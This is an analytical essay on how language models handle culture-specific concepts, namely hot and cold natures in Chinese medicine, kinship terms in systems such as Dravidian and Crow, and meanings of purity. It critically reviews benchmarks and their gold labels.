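The closest experiment on literal reading concerns the names of medicines. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to list the ingredients of 220 ready-made medicines picked at random from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. New Snow Tablets, which contain no snow, treat fevers, so the name presumably alludes to their cooling effect, which is the humoral sense of "cold".

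All eight models were small or old. They were GPT-3.5-Turbo, a Chinese version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-7B, HuatuoGPT2-7B and four versions of BianCang, a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese medicine. Each got most of the medicines wrong.

One mistake was to infer a medicine's ingredients from its name. When the researchers asked a BianCang model about Saiga Horn Capsules, it listed only saiga horn, but the capsules have ten ingredients. Li and colleagues give examples of this literal reading but don't count how often it happened, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

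The researchers did count a second mistake, in which models defaulted to common herbs. Liquorice is an ingredient in 55 of the 220 medicines, but one BianCang model listed it for 153. HuatuoGPT2 listed ten herbs for a tablet made entirely of tea leaves. When they asked whether tea was the only ingredient, the model answered no and repeated its list. A model that defaults to common patterns when it is unsure could make the same kind of mistake with "hot", which usually refers to temperature in English text.

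In a second test, the researchers gave the models a medicine with a list of ingredients and asked whether the two matched. Half of the lists were correct, and the researchers had replaced half of the ingredients in the others. The Llama model answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. When the researchers added the ten most relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia to each question (retrieval-augmented generation), its accuracy rose to 82%, but it still accepted 39 of the 110 wrong lists.

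The test was open-book, because the entries came from the same pharmacopoeia as the gold labels. The new prompt also warned the model not to infer ingredients from names, so we can't separate the effect of the entries from that of the warning. The 50% starting point was also low, since DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 71% without help. Retrieval would probably help with hot and cold natures that appear in a reference book, but less with a family's view of yogurt, which the book may contradict.

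### What do the medical benchmarks test?

Language models do well on written exams in Chinese medicine. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MTCMB*, tested 14 models, and several scored above 85% on questions from practitioners' exams. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 94%. But when asked to name every disease and syndrome that applied to a description of symptoms, Doubao scored only 34%.

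Hot and cold matter in that second task because a syndrome often specifies one or the other. A common cold, for example, may be "wind-cold" or "wind-heat", and practitioners treat the first with warming herbs and the second with cooling ones. Kong and colleagues note that "wind" and "dampness" also have special meanings here. Still, the low scores don't show that models confuse hot with cold, because a model received no credit for a case if it missed even one label.

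Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, found a similar gap with a larger set of 25,620 questions and newer models, including GPT-5. Accuracy reached 90.6% when models picked a prescription from five options. When they had to write the prescription, the score was 32.7 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missing and extra herbs. Part of this gap may come from the reference answers. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that one set of symptoms can justify several syndromes or treatments, so a model may lose marks for a prescription that another good doctor would write.

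The natures of herbs come up most directly in the 485 questions about Chinese drugs in *TCM-5CEval* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The best of 15 models, Kimi K2, scored 0.749 out of 1 on these questions, and GPT-5 scored 0.666. However, the score also covers the composition of formulas, the processing of herbs and the safety of combinations, so a model could answer everything about hot and cold correctly and still score badly, or the reverse.

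Huang and colleagues also presented each single-choice question with its options in five different orders and gave credit only if the model was right every time. Every model's score fell. On questions about acupuncture and massage, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 0.787 to 0.470, which means many of its correct answers had depended on where the correct option appeared.

The headline scores on tests from India and Iran also don't isolate knowledge of hot and cold. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,972 exam questions on Ayurvedic pharmacology and therapeutics. GPT-4o scored 60% on Ayurveda as a whole, compared with 76% on Indian law. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (Shamsfard, Saaberi and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 Persian questions on complementary medicine, some of them about temperament. Llama3-70B, an older model, answered 27% of the 100 fully correctly.

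Even a separate score would answer only part of the question, because Huang and colleagues began every prompt by telling the model that it was an expert in Chinese medicine. That indicates which sense of "hot" is meant. A woman who asks an assistant what to have for lunch is unlikely to give it that hint, and the earlier canteen example shows how badly an observer can go wrong without considering balance. The exams measure whether a model can recall the classes when asked for them, and models may be much better at that than at recognising when the classes matter.

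*FAM-Bench* (Mao, Medisetti and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday advice. It tests eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,500 questions about which dishes suit people across 13 health conditions. The correct answers follow clinical dietary guidance and ignore hot and cold natures, so the benchmark can't show whether a model understands a user who cares about them. It also doesn't address what a model should recommend if the humoral choice would endanger the user's health.

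Models were much better at judging whether a dish was suitable (average F1 score of 46) than at identifying the ingredients that made it so (30). A model could likewise recommend mung bean soup to someone who is bodily hot for the wrong reason, such as that the soup is light and low in fat. This would pass as understanding in a test that checked only the recommendation.

No published test seems to cover everyday hot-cold reasoning in language models, but the second experiment by Yu and colleagues could be adapted into one with few changes. A tester would describe a user in China with the symptoms of *shàng huǒ* and ask the model whether the user should order lamb jelly or crab jelly, both straight from the refrigerator, and why. The prompt wouldn't mention Chinese medicine. The tester would then replace the symptoms with those of bodily cold and see whether the model's choice changed. A third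 version would describe a user who has the same symptoms but says she doesn't believe in hot and cold foods. A model that still chose crab for her because of its nature would be classifying the food correctly but applying the classification to someone who doesn't accept it.

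## What do kin terms mean beyond family trees, and where do models fail?

Calling someone *mother* or *brother* puts that person in a class, which often determines how the two people should treat each other and whether they may marry. The Tzeltal interviewees wavered over which plants were hot, but people seldom hesitate over whom to call mother. This gives a tester firmer answers to check a model against, but the tester may be tempted to treat the family tree as the whole meaning.

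### Seven ways to sort relatives

The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan compared kin terms from around the world in an 1871 survey. Anthropologists still sort kinship systems into types that grew out of his work, most of them named after a people who use the system. The labels are awkward; English speakers, for example, have an "Eskimo" system, which many anthropologists now prefer to call "Inuit" or "lineal". The table shows the nearest English equivalent of each system's terms for four relatives.

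| System | Father's brother | Father's brother's son | Father's sister's son | Mother's brother's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eskimo | uncle | cousin | cousin | cousin |
| Sudanese | own term | own term | own term | own term |
| Hawaiian | father | brother | brother | brother |
| Iroquois | father | brother | cross-cousin | cross-cousin |
| Dravidian | father | brother | cross-cousin | cross-cousin |
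| Crow | father | brother | father | son or nephew |
| Omaha | father | brother | son or nephew | mother's brother |

Cross-cousins are the children of a brother and a sister. Parallel cousins are the children of two brothers or two sisters, and in five of the seven systems they count as siblings.

Crow and Omaha systems use the same kin term for relatives of different generations. In a Crow system, the men of the father's matrilineal line (traced through his mother) are all "fathers". The father's sister belongs to that line and passes membership to her son, so he is a "father" too, even as an infant. Omaha systems are the mirror image, and a boy on the mother's side can be a "mother's brother".

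Iroquois and Dravidian systems look identical in the table because they differ only in how they classify more distant relatives. Suppose a man's father has a male cross-cousin. In an Iroquois system, that cousin is another "father", so the cousin's daughter counts as the man's sister. In a Dravidian system, the cousin belongs with the mother's brothers, and his daughter is a possible wife for the man.

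### Two cousins in a Dravidian system

Dravidian systems are typical of southern India. Smirnitskaya, following the anthropologist Thomas Trautmann, places their northern limit in central India. Hindi speakers, further north, don't distinguish cross-cousins from parallel cousins.

Take an invented Tamil man, Kumar. His father's brother has a daughter, Meena, and his father's sister has a daughter, Devi. English speakers would call both women his cousins, and he is equally closely related to them genetically. The Dravidian classification separates them in a few steps:

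1. Two brothers count as equivalent, so Kumar's father's brother is a kind of father. Tamil speakers call him *periyappa* ("big father") if he is older than the father and *chithappa* ("little father") if he is younger.
2. A father's daughter is a sister, so Meena is Kumar's sister and he can't marry her.
3. A brother and a sister do not count as equivalent, so his father's sister is not a parent. She is his *athai*.
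4. Her daughter Devi is a cross-cousin, and therefore a possible wife.

The rule has no genealogical limit, according to *Dravidian systems of kinship*. Kumar's grandfather's brother counts as a grandfather, that man's son as a father, and the son's daughter as a sister, although in English she is a second cousin. The rule is regular enough that Barbosa de Almeida (2010), in *On the Structure of Dravidian Relationship Systems*, could propose a calculus that generates the whole classification.

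According to *Tamil*, an encyclopedia entry, women are either sisters or marriageable cross-cousins to a Tamil man. Among these cousins, most groups prefer the mother's brother's daughter as a wife, and some prefer the father's sister's daughter. The word database CLICS lists *marumakaṉ* as both "nephew" and a man's "son-in-law", so a nephew who marries his uncle's daughter keeps the same kin term.

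A matchmaking service that stored relatives under English kin terms would list both Devi and Meena as Kumar's "cousins." He is happy to meet Devi but appalled at the suggestion of Meena, whom he considers a sister. The service might infer that he is lukewarm about marrying cousins, when he has no opinion about cousins as a group. It would eventually suggest another woman he considers a sister.

### Duties, respect and strangers

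Customs other than marriage also depend on the class. In Tamil families, a mother's brother traditionally brings gifts to her children and takes part in their ceremonies, such as an ear-piercing. The employee with two mothers in the earlier example owed mourning to both.

Kin terms also show respect. *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) explains that many Bangladeshis consider it rude to address an elder by name alone, and that they extend kin terms to neighbours and strangers. A speaker judges a stranger's age, sex and social position, then picks a term such as *bhai* (brother), *apa* (elder sister) or *chacha* (father's brother). Tamil speakers similarly extend the words for elder brother, elder sister and younger brother. A Tamil grammar from the University of Pennsylvania describes this usage as a mixture of politeness and familiarity, and gives an example from a radio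 play in which a tea-master addresses robbers as "elder brother".

An assistant that took these kin terms literally would wrongly identify people as the tea-master's relatives. If it managed a Bangladeshi user's contacts, it might also add the rickshaw driver she calls *chacha* to the guest list for a family wedding. The opposite mistake would be to treat every *chacha* as a courtesy title and leave out her real uncle.

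### Is genealogy the outsider's frame?

In *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984), the American anthropologist David Schneider argued that the problem went deeper than mistranslation, because anthropologists had projected onto everyone else a European conviction that kinship is about blood. If he was right, a diagram of births and marriages is another culturally specific concept that outsiders have mistaken for a neutral description.

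His main example was his own fieldwork on Yap, an island in Micronesia. He first described the relationship between a *citamangen* and a *fak* as that of father and child, but later decided that it rested on land and work. The *fak* earned rights in the land by deferring to the *citamangen* and working for him, and could lose those rights by neglecting these duties. Yapese people had also told him that sex did not cause pregnancy. If they believed this, they could hardly have used *citamangen* to mean "the man who begot me".

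Kin terms can also describe ties created by breastfeeding, known as milk kinship. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) notes that Arabic dialects have terms for "breastfeeding brothers" as well as blood brothers. Islamic law generally forbids marriage between two children nursed by the same woman, even when they are not related on an ordinary family tree.

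One reply to Schneider, developed mainly by the anthropologist Harold Scheffler, is that people with several mothers can usually pick out the one who bore them, often by adding a word such as "true" or "own". This suggests that the birth mother is the central case of "mother" and that speakers extend the term from her to other women. Schneider's critics can still accept that the word means more than birth.

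There is also statistical evidence that genealogy matters. Having more kin terms makes it clearer who is meant but makes the vocabulary more complicated. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025) builds on work by Charles Kemp and Terry Regier, who found that real kin vocabularies lie close to the best possible trade-off between the two. Kemp and Regier defined the terms by parentage, sex and age. If those features were irrelevant to speakers, it would be odd for terms defined by them to be so efficient. However, the calculation starts from a family tree, so it cannot account for milk brothers, the *fak*'s work or the rickshaw driver.

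Genealogy gives a good first guess about whom a kin term covers, but it is a poor reason to correct the speaker. If a user says that a woman is her mother and the system finds no birth link between them, that is evidence of how the user uses the word "mother".

### When the other language has more words

The reverse problem arises when the target language makes distinctions that English doesn't. Khalilia and colleagues used Google Translate to translate "my sister is ten years older than me" into Javanese, and the result meant "my younger sibling is ten years older than me". Javanese has *mbakyu* for an elder sister and *adhi* for a younger sibling of either sex, but no general word for a sister. Google Translate used *adhi* even though the rest of the sentence ruled it out.

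*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of mistake in Japanese, where "my brother is younger than me" came out as "my elder brother is younger than me". The same sentence also went wrong in Mongolian and Hungarian. Khalilia and colleagues got an Arabic translation in which a male cousin gives birth to twins, because the system translated "cousin" as "father's brother's son".

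These examples are several years old, and newer systems may handle them correctly. They are also easy to spot because each mistranslation contradicts itself. Using *adhi* in "my sister is visiting" would produce no such contradiction.

Khishigsuren and colleagues tried to count such gaps on a large scale. They started with 198 kinship concepts and called a concept a gap in a language if speakers could express it only by freely combining words. "Father's elder brother" is a gap in English, while "elder brother" is a fixed enough phrase to count as a term. They found 37,370 gaps across 699 languages. The total depends on how fixed a phrase must be to count as a term. Khalilia and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier count, list "elder brother" as a gap in English.

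### KinshipQA: applying a system by name

To test models on whole systems, Sun and Kazakov built a benchmark called KinshipQA. They simulated a population of 60 to 70 people for each of the seven types, with marriages that followed the system's rules. A program turned the relevant births and marriages into plain English sentences and generated 3,134 questions. Some ask for a stated fact (who is John's father?), some require a chain of relations or a count, and about a third concern cultural classification. They tested six small or mid-range models, all now old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

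On average, the six models answered 94.3% of questions correctly for the Eskimo and Sudanese systems and 81.0% for the other five. (The paper's averages, 96.0% and 81.8%, include only the three open-weight models.) In those five systems, accuracy was 90.0% on questions where the cultural and biological answers agreed and 66.4% where they differed. The drop was largest for Omaha, from 91.7% to 51.9%, and smallest for Dravidian, from 88.0% to 78.5%.

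Sun and Kazakov present the 66.4% and 90.0% as a split of the cultural questions alone. That can't be right, because the open-weight models scored only about 59% on the cultural questions in those systems, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The scores for all questions fall between the two figures, so the split probably covers every type of question. If so, the 90.0% includes simple look-ups, which almost every model gets right, and part of the drop reflects harder questions.

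Comparing only cultural questions avoids this problem, and the difference becomes larger. The open-weight models got about 94% of these questions right for the Eskimo and Sudanese kinship systems, and 59% for the other systems. The number of steps in the chain doesn't explain the difference either. On four-step questions, which mostly concern biological relations, accuracy was about the same for both groups of kinship systems (86.7% and 86.1%). On three-step questions, where the classification rules apply more often, accuracy was 97.6% for Eskimo and Sudanese and 68.5% for the others.

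The prompts contain the family facts, a question that names the kinship system, and an instruction to give only the answer, but they do not state the system's rules. A model asked to list someone's "classificatory mothers according to the Crow system" must first supply the anthropological definition of "Crow", a label that few people who use such a system would know. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model lacks this definition, not that it is unable to set English categories aside.

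Sun and Kazakov favour the second explanation, saying that models cited the rules correctly but then failed to apply them. They had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B reason step by step, then classified the errors by hand. In 81 of 382 errors, the model fell back on English terminology, for example by calling a classificatory mother an aunt. More errors (206) came from stopping a generation short or miscounting, which happened in every kinship system. The published breakdown has no count of answers that stated the right rule and then broke it, so it doesn't settle the question. Testing models with each system's rules in the prompt would settle it.

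The gold labels also raise a problem about what "mother" means. In one Crow example, Samantha's mother is Lisa and Lisa's sister is Michelle. A model listed both women as Samantha's classificatory mothers and was marked wrong because the gold label is Michelle alone. Anthropologists do often use "classificatory mother" only for mothers other than the birth mother. But Samantha would use one term for both women, and the model correctly listed everyone that term covers. Sun and Kazakov attribute this kind of answer to "cultural default thinking", although the label depends on a distinction between birth mothers and other mothers that the kin term doesn't make.

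The seven systems provide fewer than seven separate tests because two pairs share the same labels in the published list of classifications. Sudanese has the same labels as Eskimo, with "cousin" for all four kinds of first cousin, even though a Sudanese system should have a term for each. That may be why their scores are almost identical (94.2% and 94.3%). Both scores show that models do well where the English answer is correct. Iroquois and Dravidian also share labels, yet the open-weight models scored 58% on cultural questions for one and 72% for the other. Sun and Kazakov suggest that models have seen more text about Dravidian kinship. The particular families could also be responsible, since each system has only one simulated population.

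### What if the model gets a definition and time to think?

*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested newer models on something close to the missing condition, using 500 family puzzles in two versions each. One version used ordinary English, such as "Ben is a parent of Eric". The other used made-up words, defining "nuk(x,y)" to mean that x is a parent of y and "wug(x,y)" to mean that x and y are siblings.

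When the models had to answer immediately, all four did worse with made-up words than with English ones. Gemma 4 26B fell from 96.8% to 70.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 64.6% to 29.0%. The strongest, Qwen3.8-Max, fell only from 98.4% to 93.0%. When Pashby let them reason for up to 512 tokens first, the difference nearly disappeared. Gemma 4 26B then scored 99.8% with English words and 98.6% with made-up ones.

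KinshipQA's main test allowed no visible reasoning, so it may understate what the tested models could do, and newer models would probably score higher. But Pashby's made-up words stood for ordinary English concepts, and no puzzle required a model to call an aunt "mother". Pashby's results therefore show that models can follow an unfamiliar definition, but not that they can follow one that contradicts a familiar word.

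### Choosing a term and producing it

In daily use, people are more likely to ask an assistant for a birthday message to an uncle than to ask it to apply the Omaha system. Pardasani and Singh collected 4,500 messages by asking five open-weight models for birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, addressed to 25 kinds of relative. About half of the prompts were deliberately vague ("my uncle"). The main results come from the other half, which specified the relation ("my father's elder brother"). A message counted as correct if it contained an accepted term in the right script.

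Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test, in which they picked the right term for each relation from four options.

| Model | Produced an accepted term | Chose the right term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49% | – |
| Sarvam-M | 40% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 78% |

On matched relations, both models scored about 54 percentage points higher when choosing a kin term from four options than when producing it themselves. Pardasani and Singh call this a gap between test formats, not evidence that the models know the terms but fail to use them. The four options included the right answer, and the wrong ones were not closely related to it, so a model could often eliminate them without knowing the term.

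Llama's gap is also partly due to the script it used for Korean. It answered all 162 detailed Korean prompts in Latin letters, so it scored zero in Korean, although it had chosen the right Korean term every time. Without Korean, it chose correctly for 66% of relations and produced an accepted term in 37% of messages. This reduces the gap by nearly half, from 54 points to 29, which is still substantial.

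The scoring can pass a message that greets the wrong relative but mentions the right term in an explanation, and it can fail a message for using a regional variant. About half of the failed messages (672 of 1,290) contained another kin term from the researchers' list, as expected if the model had picked the wrong relative. Relatives by marriage were among the hardest for the models, which produced an accepted term for a husband's sister's husband only 4% of the time.

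GPT-OSS used the word for a father's mother in messages to a maternal grandmother, and this mistake was part of a pattern. In Hindi, it was 90 points more accurate for relatives on the father's side than for their counterparts on the mother's side. For GLM-5.1 the gap was only 3 points, so the bias isn't inevitable. In Korean, the models did better with paternal grandparents than with maternal ones but worse with a father's sister than with a mother's sister, and these differences largely cancelled out.

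### The Tamil labels for nephews and nieces

The Tamil answers appear to contain a mistake about Dravidian kinship. The gold label is *marumagan* (also spelled *marumakaṉ*) for both a brother's son and a sister's son, and *marumagal* for a brother's or sister's daughter. The prompts don't specify whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

Under the rule that separated Meena from Devi, the term for a sibling's son depends on the speaker's sex. Kumar and his brother count as equivalent, so Kumar calls his brother's son *makan*, "son", and his sister's son *marumagan*. Kumar's sister would do the reverse, calling her sister's son "son" and her brother's son *marumagan*. The reconstruction of early Dravidian kinship that Smirnitskaya reproduces from Trautmann groups a man's brother's children with his own and puts his sister's children in a separate class. *Tamil Kinship* (2014), a post on a personal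 blog, gives the same rule for present-day Tamil, listing *marumagan* for a woman's brother's son and *marumagal* for a man's sister's daughter.

So each of these four labels is right for speakers of one sex and wrong for the other. If a model assumed the writer was a man and called his brother's son *makan*, it would be following the Dravidian rule, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. Pardasani and Singh split some Korean prompts by the speaker's sex, because the Korean word for an elder brother depends on it, but they didn't do this for Tamil.

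Two native speakers checked the Tamil list and the second approved it without changes, so everyday usage may be looser than the anthropologists' rule. *Tamil Kinship* also mentions that words vary by region and clan. But the reviewers worked from a table of English relations such as "brother's son", which did not prompt them to consider who was speaking. They may therefore have missed an English category in the gold labels, even though they would use the right term at home.

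The effect on the main scores is small. Four relations make up about 5% of the 77 combinations of relation, language and speaker, so even if every answer to them had been marked wrongly, no score would move by more than about five points. The labels matter more for the comparison between the father's and mother's sides. Pardasani and Singh estimated noise from four pairs of Tamil relations that share a gold label, since any difference within a pair should be accidental. The average difference was about 11 points. But two of those pairs are the nephews and nieces, who should not share a label for any one speaker. The grandparent pairs, which should share a label, differed by 13 and 23 points, so the noise is probably nearer 18 points. That is still far less than the 90-point difference for GPT-OSS in Hindi.

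### The right aunt in the wrong community

*BANGLASOCIALBENCH* comes closer to testing how people use kin terms socially. Native Bangla speakers wrote and checked its 1,719 questions, and twelve models answered them in Bangla. In one question, a teenager on a railway platform asks an elderly stranger to stand at the end of the queue, and the model must pick a suitable form of address from four kin terms. A separate set of 345 puzzles tests only family relations, with questions such as who the daughter of someone's aunt's father's son would be.

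The two strongest models on the puzzles were weaker on forms of address. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 92% of the puzzles and chose an acceptable form of address 81% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89% and 75%. The real gap is probably larger, because guessing scores higher on the address questions, many of which have only three options and some of which have two correct answers. But the address score mostly concerns pronouns, and only 155 of its 982 questions are about addressing people in social situations like the one on the platform. With pronouns, most models were too formal, especially when an older person spoke to a younger one.

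Bangla kin terms also vary with religion. Hindus call a father's sister *pishi*, while Muslims call her *fupu*. *Dada* means an elder brother in Hindu families and a father's father in Muslim ones, so a model that learns only one meaning will misplace a relative by two generations in the other community. Sijan and colleagues stated a person's religion or implied it with a name, such as Arnab Roy for a Hindu, and recorded when a model used the other community's term.

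The twelve models used one religious group's kin terms for the other in 560 cases, and 439 of these (78%) went in the same direction. The paper is inconsistent about which direction that was. The main text describes models using Muslim terms for Hindus, but the caption to the detailed counts defines the larger group as Hindu terms used for Muslims. The main text is more plausible because the prompts asked for Bangladeshi usage and about nine in ten Bangladeshis are Muslim, so a model that fell back on the majority's words would use Muslim terms for Hindus. The counts don't show how often models get the term right.

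A test based on family trees would miss these errors. *Pishi* and *fupu* both mean father's sister, so a model that has Arnab Roy greet his *fupu* gets the relationship right, even though it uses the Muslim word for a character whose name suggests he is Hindu.

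## What does "purity" mean, and can it be measured as one value?

*Pishi* and *fupu* are two words for the same relative. "Pure" causes the opposite problem, because translators use it for ideas that have little in common. Psychologists have nevertheless built a questionnaire that gives each person a single purity score, and researchers now give this questionnaire to language models.

### Dirt and impurity in three traditions

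The priests Alley studied at Banaras believe that purity is a permanent quality of the goddess Ganga and that she purifies people who bathe in her river, however dirty the water is.

In Islamic law, purity is partly a state that a person enters and leaves several times a day. Before praying, Muslims wash their face and forearms, wipe their head, and wash or wipe their feet. Sleeping, passing wind or using the toilet ends the state, even if the person is still clean. Someone who has no water can restore it by touching clean earth and wiping their face and hands, though this doesn't make them cleaner. Suppose a user tells an assistant she showered this morning and has since napped, and asks whether she needs to wash before she prays. An assistant that equates purity with cleanliness will say no, and her prayer will be invalid.

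Islamic law also concerns dirt. Worshippers must clean substances such as urine and blood off their bodies and clothes, and water becomes unfit for ritual washing if an impure substance changes its colour, taste or smell. By that rule, a stretch of the Ganges that smelled of sewage would be unfit for a Muslim's ritual washing, although a Hindu priest could still call it pure.

The schools of Islamic law also disagree about what ends the state of purity. Shafi'i jurists generally hold that touching an unrelated person of the opposite sex does, and Hanafi jurists hold that it does not. If a benchmark asked about this without naming a school, its gold label would be wrong for many millions of Muslims.

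In the caste system, purity is a rank that people inherit. Brahmins, traditionally priests, are at the top, and groups whose traditional work involves leather, corpses or human waste are at the bottom. People who accept the ranking consider a man from one of the lowest groups impure even if he has just washed and has never done that work. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, but caste still affects whom people marry, hire and eat with. If a family asks an assistant to find a cook from a "pure" household, an assistant that takes the word literally may look for a food-hygiene certificate. It would then miss that the family is asking it to discriminate, and so couldn't consider whether to help.

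### Is pollution a kind of disorder?

In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas proposed a single explanation for different purity rules. Dirt, she argued, is "matter out of place". Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on a dining table. Every community sorts the world into classes and treats things as polluting when they fall between classes or turn up in the wrong one. Her best-known example was the ban on pork in Leviticus, which permits eating land animals only if they have cloven hooves and chew the cud. Pigs have cloven hooves but don't chew the cud.

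If Douglas was right, a system that learned how a community classifies things could work out what the community considers polluting. It would also stop treating ritual rules as primitive hygiene, a view she strongly opposed.

A serious objection is that disorder and pollution often occur separately. The anthropologist Anna Meigs, who worked in Papua New Guinea, argued in 1978 that many things are out of place without polluting anyone. A letter in the wrong file is one example. Many communities that have no trouble classifying corpses and excrement still consider them polluting. Douglas herself later gave up her explanation of the forbidden animals in Leviticus.

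The theory is also easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Cow dung on the wall of a prayer room looks like matter out of place, yet Hindu priests use it to purify the room. Douglas could reply that the dung belongs there in the Hindu scheme, but an observer would know this only after learning that it purifies, which the theory was supposed to predict. An AI system can use her account as a reason to look for a local classification, but it still has to learn what is in that classification from the people who use it.

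### From interviews in India to a questionnaire

Psychologists became interested in purity after the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues interviewed people in Chicago and Brahmins in India. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death.

*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) offers two possible explanations for the answer. The Brahmins spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body, which suggests that they cared about purity for its own sake. But they also believed that the chicken would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, so they may have been condemning harm to the father. Someone in Chicago who shared that belief might well agree with them. As with the woman in the canteen, an apparently unusual value may be a common value combined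 with an unusual belief.

Shweder's group concluded that some people's morality includes an "ethics of divinity" alongside individual rights. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues made a stronger claim in Moral Foundations Theory, which explains moral judgment by several innate mechanisms, originally harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, the purity mechanism evolved to keep people away from poisonous food and diseased corpses, and later came to respond to symbolic violations, such as offences against God or the natural order. It is supposed to work through disgust and to be distinct from concerns about harm.

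The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire measured purity with questions such as whether "someone did something disgusting". Critics complained that it suited Western populations better than others, so Mohammad Atari and his colleagues published a revision in 2023, based on data from 25 populations. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) explains that the revised questionnaire has new items throughout and splits fairness into equality (similar shares for everyone) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). It has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and people rate how well each one describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. A person's purity score is the average of their ratings for the six purity statements.

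One of the six purity statements is "I believe chastity is an important virtue". Another is that people should prefer natural medicines to "chemically identical human-made ones". None of them is about washing before worship, ritually impure food, contact with the dead or a holy river. A Muslim who washes before prayer five times a day or a priest at the Ganges would probably think of such practices first.

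Aksoy credits the revision with measurement invariance, which means that the items measure the same thing in every group. But they may mostly measure attitudes to sex and the body, and invariance wouldn't make those attitudes the same as what each group calls purity.

### Nine meanings in 158 papers

Gray and colleagues found 158 psychology papers published between 1990 and 2019 that defined purity in a moral sense, and identified nine meanings in them.

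| Meaning of purity | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what causes disgust | 137 | 87% |
| Avoiding germs and contaminants | 129 | 82% |
| Chastity and avoiding sexual taboos | 124 | 78% |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | 55% |
| Respecting God | 81 | 51% |
| Spiritual integrity | 79 | 50% |
| Self-control | 40 | 25% |
| Not being immoral in general | 37 | 23% |
| Not thinking immoral thoughts | 24 | 15% |

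The counts add up to 738, so the average paper used between four and five of these meanings. Because 96% of the definitions combined at least two meanings, the variation did not come only from different teams preferring different definitions.

Gray and colleagues also argue that psychologists define purity mainly by contrast with obvious harm to another person. They count 76% of the definitions as doing so, but this is generous because only 16% include an explicit statement that purity violations need not involve harm. The other 60% only list purity and harm as different kinds of concern, which any theory with several categories has to do.

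The researchers chose the nine groupings of meanings themselves, and they accept that someone else might find more or fewer. They also favour a rival theory, in which all moral judgment depends on perceived harm. Two related experiments, led by DiMaggio, depend less on how the researchers interpreted the papers. American participants rated how similar pairs of stories were, using stories that psychologists had used to illustrate moral violations. Pairs of purity stories averaged 2.27, compared with 2.76 for harm and 2.89 for loyalty. Participants also thought the purity stories matched the definition of purity less well than the harm and loyalty stories matched theirs.

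Purity seems messier than other moral concepts, at least as psychologists have studied it. This may be partly because of the stories used in the studies, which involve consensual incest, selling one's soul and crawling around naked on a stage. A sample of rules that one community actually follows might be more coherent.

In *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism* (2023), Graham, Atari, Morteza Dehghani and Haidt defend the purity foundation in response to a paper that explained puritanical rules as a way to train self-control and so make people more cooperative. They argue that this account wrongly treats the purity foundation as unrelated to cooperation. They also reject the step from cooperation, in a broad sense, to a single basis for all moral thinking, whether harm or fairness, because they consider it incoherent and in conflict with evidence about why people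 moralise self-control.

The second argument also counts against the harm theory that Gray and colleagues prefer. In an earlier exchange on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, defenders of the foundations agreed that the harm theory was simpler but asked whether it was too good to be true. Neither argument addresses the complaint that researchers use one word for nine things. Kollareth and Russell (2023) also doubt that purity is separate. In *Purity is not a distinct moral domain*, they argue that purity violations overlap with other moral violations, and that neither disgust nor a tainted soul sets them apart.

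Work on value learning can proceed before the debate between Haidt's and Gray's groups is settled. If Haidt's group is right, the same mechanism responds to sex before marriage in one person and to a missed ablution in another, so a system needs information about which acts trigger it in each person. If Gray's group is right, the system needs that information and also the person's beliefs about who gets hurt. In both cases, a single number for purity leaves out most of the information the system needs.

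### How do language models score?

Researchers test a language model by asking it to rate each statement. Aksoy did this with four small or old models in eight languages, repeating the questionnaire 100 times in each. The table shows the models' average purity scores, with English, French, Spanish and Russian counted as Western languages.

| Model | Western languages | Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese |
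|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.37 | 3.06 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.84 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.79 | 2.60 |

All four models scored slightly higher in the Western languages. The result for GPT-4o-mini is less certain because the published test statistic is negative, which contradicts the two averages, so either the statistic or the averages contain a misprint.

The instructions may also have affected the scores. They prohibited negative sentences about the subject, but the lowest rating, "Does not describe me at all", is a negative sentence. A model that followed the instruction would avoid that rating, and it might do so more in some languages than in others.

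Aksoy then compared the models' answers with those from 100 people per language in six of the languages. Every model's purity score differed significantly from the human scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the closest and Mistral NeMo the furthest.

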